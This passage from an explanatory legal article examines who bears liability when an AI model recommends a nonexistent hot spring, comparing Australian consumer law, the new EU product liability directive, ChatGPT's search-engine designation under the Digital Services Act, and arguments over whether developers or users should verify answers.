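Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 similarly bans misleading practices, and the competition regulator can fine companies that break the ban. An individual's right to money back is narrower. It generally depends on having bought something from, or paid, the trader responsible, but the traveler paid the driver.

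The traveler has the best chance of recovering the $160 in Australia. Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and anyone who loses money because of it can sue without proving carelessness. A developer might cite a 2013 decision in which the High Court of Australia held that Google had not made the misleading claims in advertisements it displayed. Google won because advertisers had written the claims, so the decision is a weak defense when the assistant composed the answer. Damages under this rule generally do not cover personal injury, so the traveler would need a different claim for the frostbite.

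The visitors who drove to Weldborough would have a stronger argument against Tasmania Tours, which was promoting travel, than against an AI developer. They would still have to prove that they read the article and show what the detour cost them.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends these rules to software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones. An existing assistant could come under the new rules if an update changed it substantially, for example by altering its purpose and creating a new hazard the developer had not foreseen.

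Under the directive's preamble, AI systems count as software, even if they run in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. The rules also cover products supplied free of charge in the course of business. But the preamble also says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

It is unclear whether a false recommendation of a hot spring should be treated as information or as the output of defective software. The developer can argue that a false sentence misled the traveler, just as a bad guidebook might have. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The traveler can reply that nobody wrote the recommendation in advance and that the software generated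 it while running. The preamble to the EU's new Product Liability Directive recognizes that software can cause damage "through its execution." No court has yet applied the new wording to this question.

Even if the traveler wins that argument, they cannot recover the $160 under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such damage, because its purpose is to protect health and property. The test for a product is therefore the safety people are entitled to expect. Whether a product is fit for use is a matter for contract and consumer law.

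If the traveler gets frostbite, the claim can include medical bills, lost wages and, where national law allows it, pain and suffering. The driver's fee would probably still be excluded, because the traveler paid it before the injury and not as a result of it.

The directive weakens some of the developer's usual defenses. A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and terms of use cannot exclude liability to an injured person. If the answer came partly from a fake web page, the wrongdoing of the person who made the page does not reduce the developer's liability, though the traveler's own carelessness can.

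The traveler still has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury, but a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the traveler only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can contest this, and could also argue that the public knows assistants make mistakes and so isn't entitled to expect every recommended place to exist.

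EU countries must have national laws implementing the directive in force by December 9, 2026. If a country misses the deadline, the traveler generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Countries may not make the new rules stricter or more lenient overall, but some differences will remain. For example, a developer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a country can remove this defense for particular kinds of products. The defense would be hard to use for invented places because researchers have documented the problem for years.

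| Claim against the developer | The $160 | The frostbite | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Weak | Possible in some countries | The developer rarely promises accuracy |
| Negligence | Weak | Possible | Duty of care, and the traveler's failure to check |
| EU consumer law | Possible | Possible | The developer isn't selling the trip |
| FTC Act | None | None | Only the FTC can enforce it |
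| UK consumer law | Weak | Weak | The traveler paid someone else |
| Australian consumer law | Best chance | Generally excluded | Whether the developer itself misled the traveler |
| New EU product liability rules | Excluded | Possible | Whether the answer is software or information |

### What ChatGPT's designation as a search engine changes

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already had this designation.

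OpenAI now has to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that its service could cause across society. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists risks involving illegal content, public security, elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' well-being, and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* also lists consumer protection, the area most relevant to false recommendations. OpenAI must undergo annual independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and publish a searchable record of its advertisements. Violations can cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

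It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that they apply to its search function and mostly not to ordinary conversations. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. A narrow reading would exclude answers given without a search, which have the worst record of inventing businesses.

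Designation does not mean that OpenAI has broken the law, and it does not entitle the traveler to a refund for a wrong answer. The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a violation of its rules, but the traveler would have to show that OpenAI had failed in one of its duties, such as reducing a known risk, and that this failure led to the wasted trip. One false recommendation would probably not be enough to prove this.

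An individual can also complain about alleged violations to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. Enforcement can be slow. PPC Land's timeline shows that the European Commission took two years from designating the shopping site Temu to fining it €200 million over its assessment of illegal products. Any resulting improvement will help later users more than the traveler who complained.

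### Who should check the answer

Supporters of provider liability argue that the company is better able than the customer to prevent the error. Pinsent Masons interprets *Moffatt* as reflecting this reasoning. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* makes the same case for customer-service chatbots, because businesses choose to use them and control how they operate. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich court's refusal to leave checking to users. A developer that presents a recommendation as "my pick" also has weak grounds for objecting that someone followed it.

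Another argument for making developers pay is that each loss is small. Hardly anyone will sue over $160, so a developer could cause thousands of wasted trips without paying for any of them. If it had to pay, it would have a reason to look up each place before recommending it.

People who think users should check recommendations themselves can cite the Hangzhou court, which warned that liability without fault could hinder innovation. A developer also can't know whether a traveler is daydreaming about a trip or about to hire a driver, but the traveler knows and can check a map in a minute. Developers might also charge more for their assistants if they had to cover every loss.

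The argument that users should check a recommendation is strongest for expensive or dangerous plans that are easy to verify, like a drive into the mountains. It is much weaker for Moffatt, who asked the airline about its own rules, and for patients who can't easily find out what title a surgeon holds. It also depends on the developer having checked too. A general assistant can easily search for a hot spring before naming it, and a developer that skips this step has a weak argument that the user should have been more careful.

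A fault-based rule would reflect this difference, but it would not make a lawsuit over $160 worthwhile. Claims by organizations on behalf of many consumers are more practical. The EU already has rules for such representative actions, and the new product liability directive leaves them in place. In Hamm, a consumer association rather than a patient took the clinic to court.
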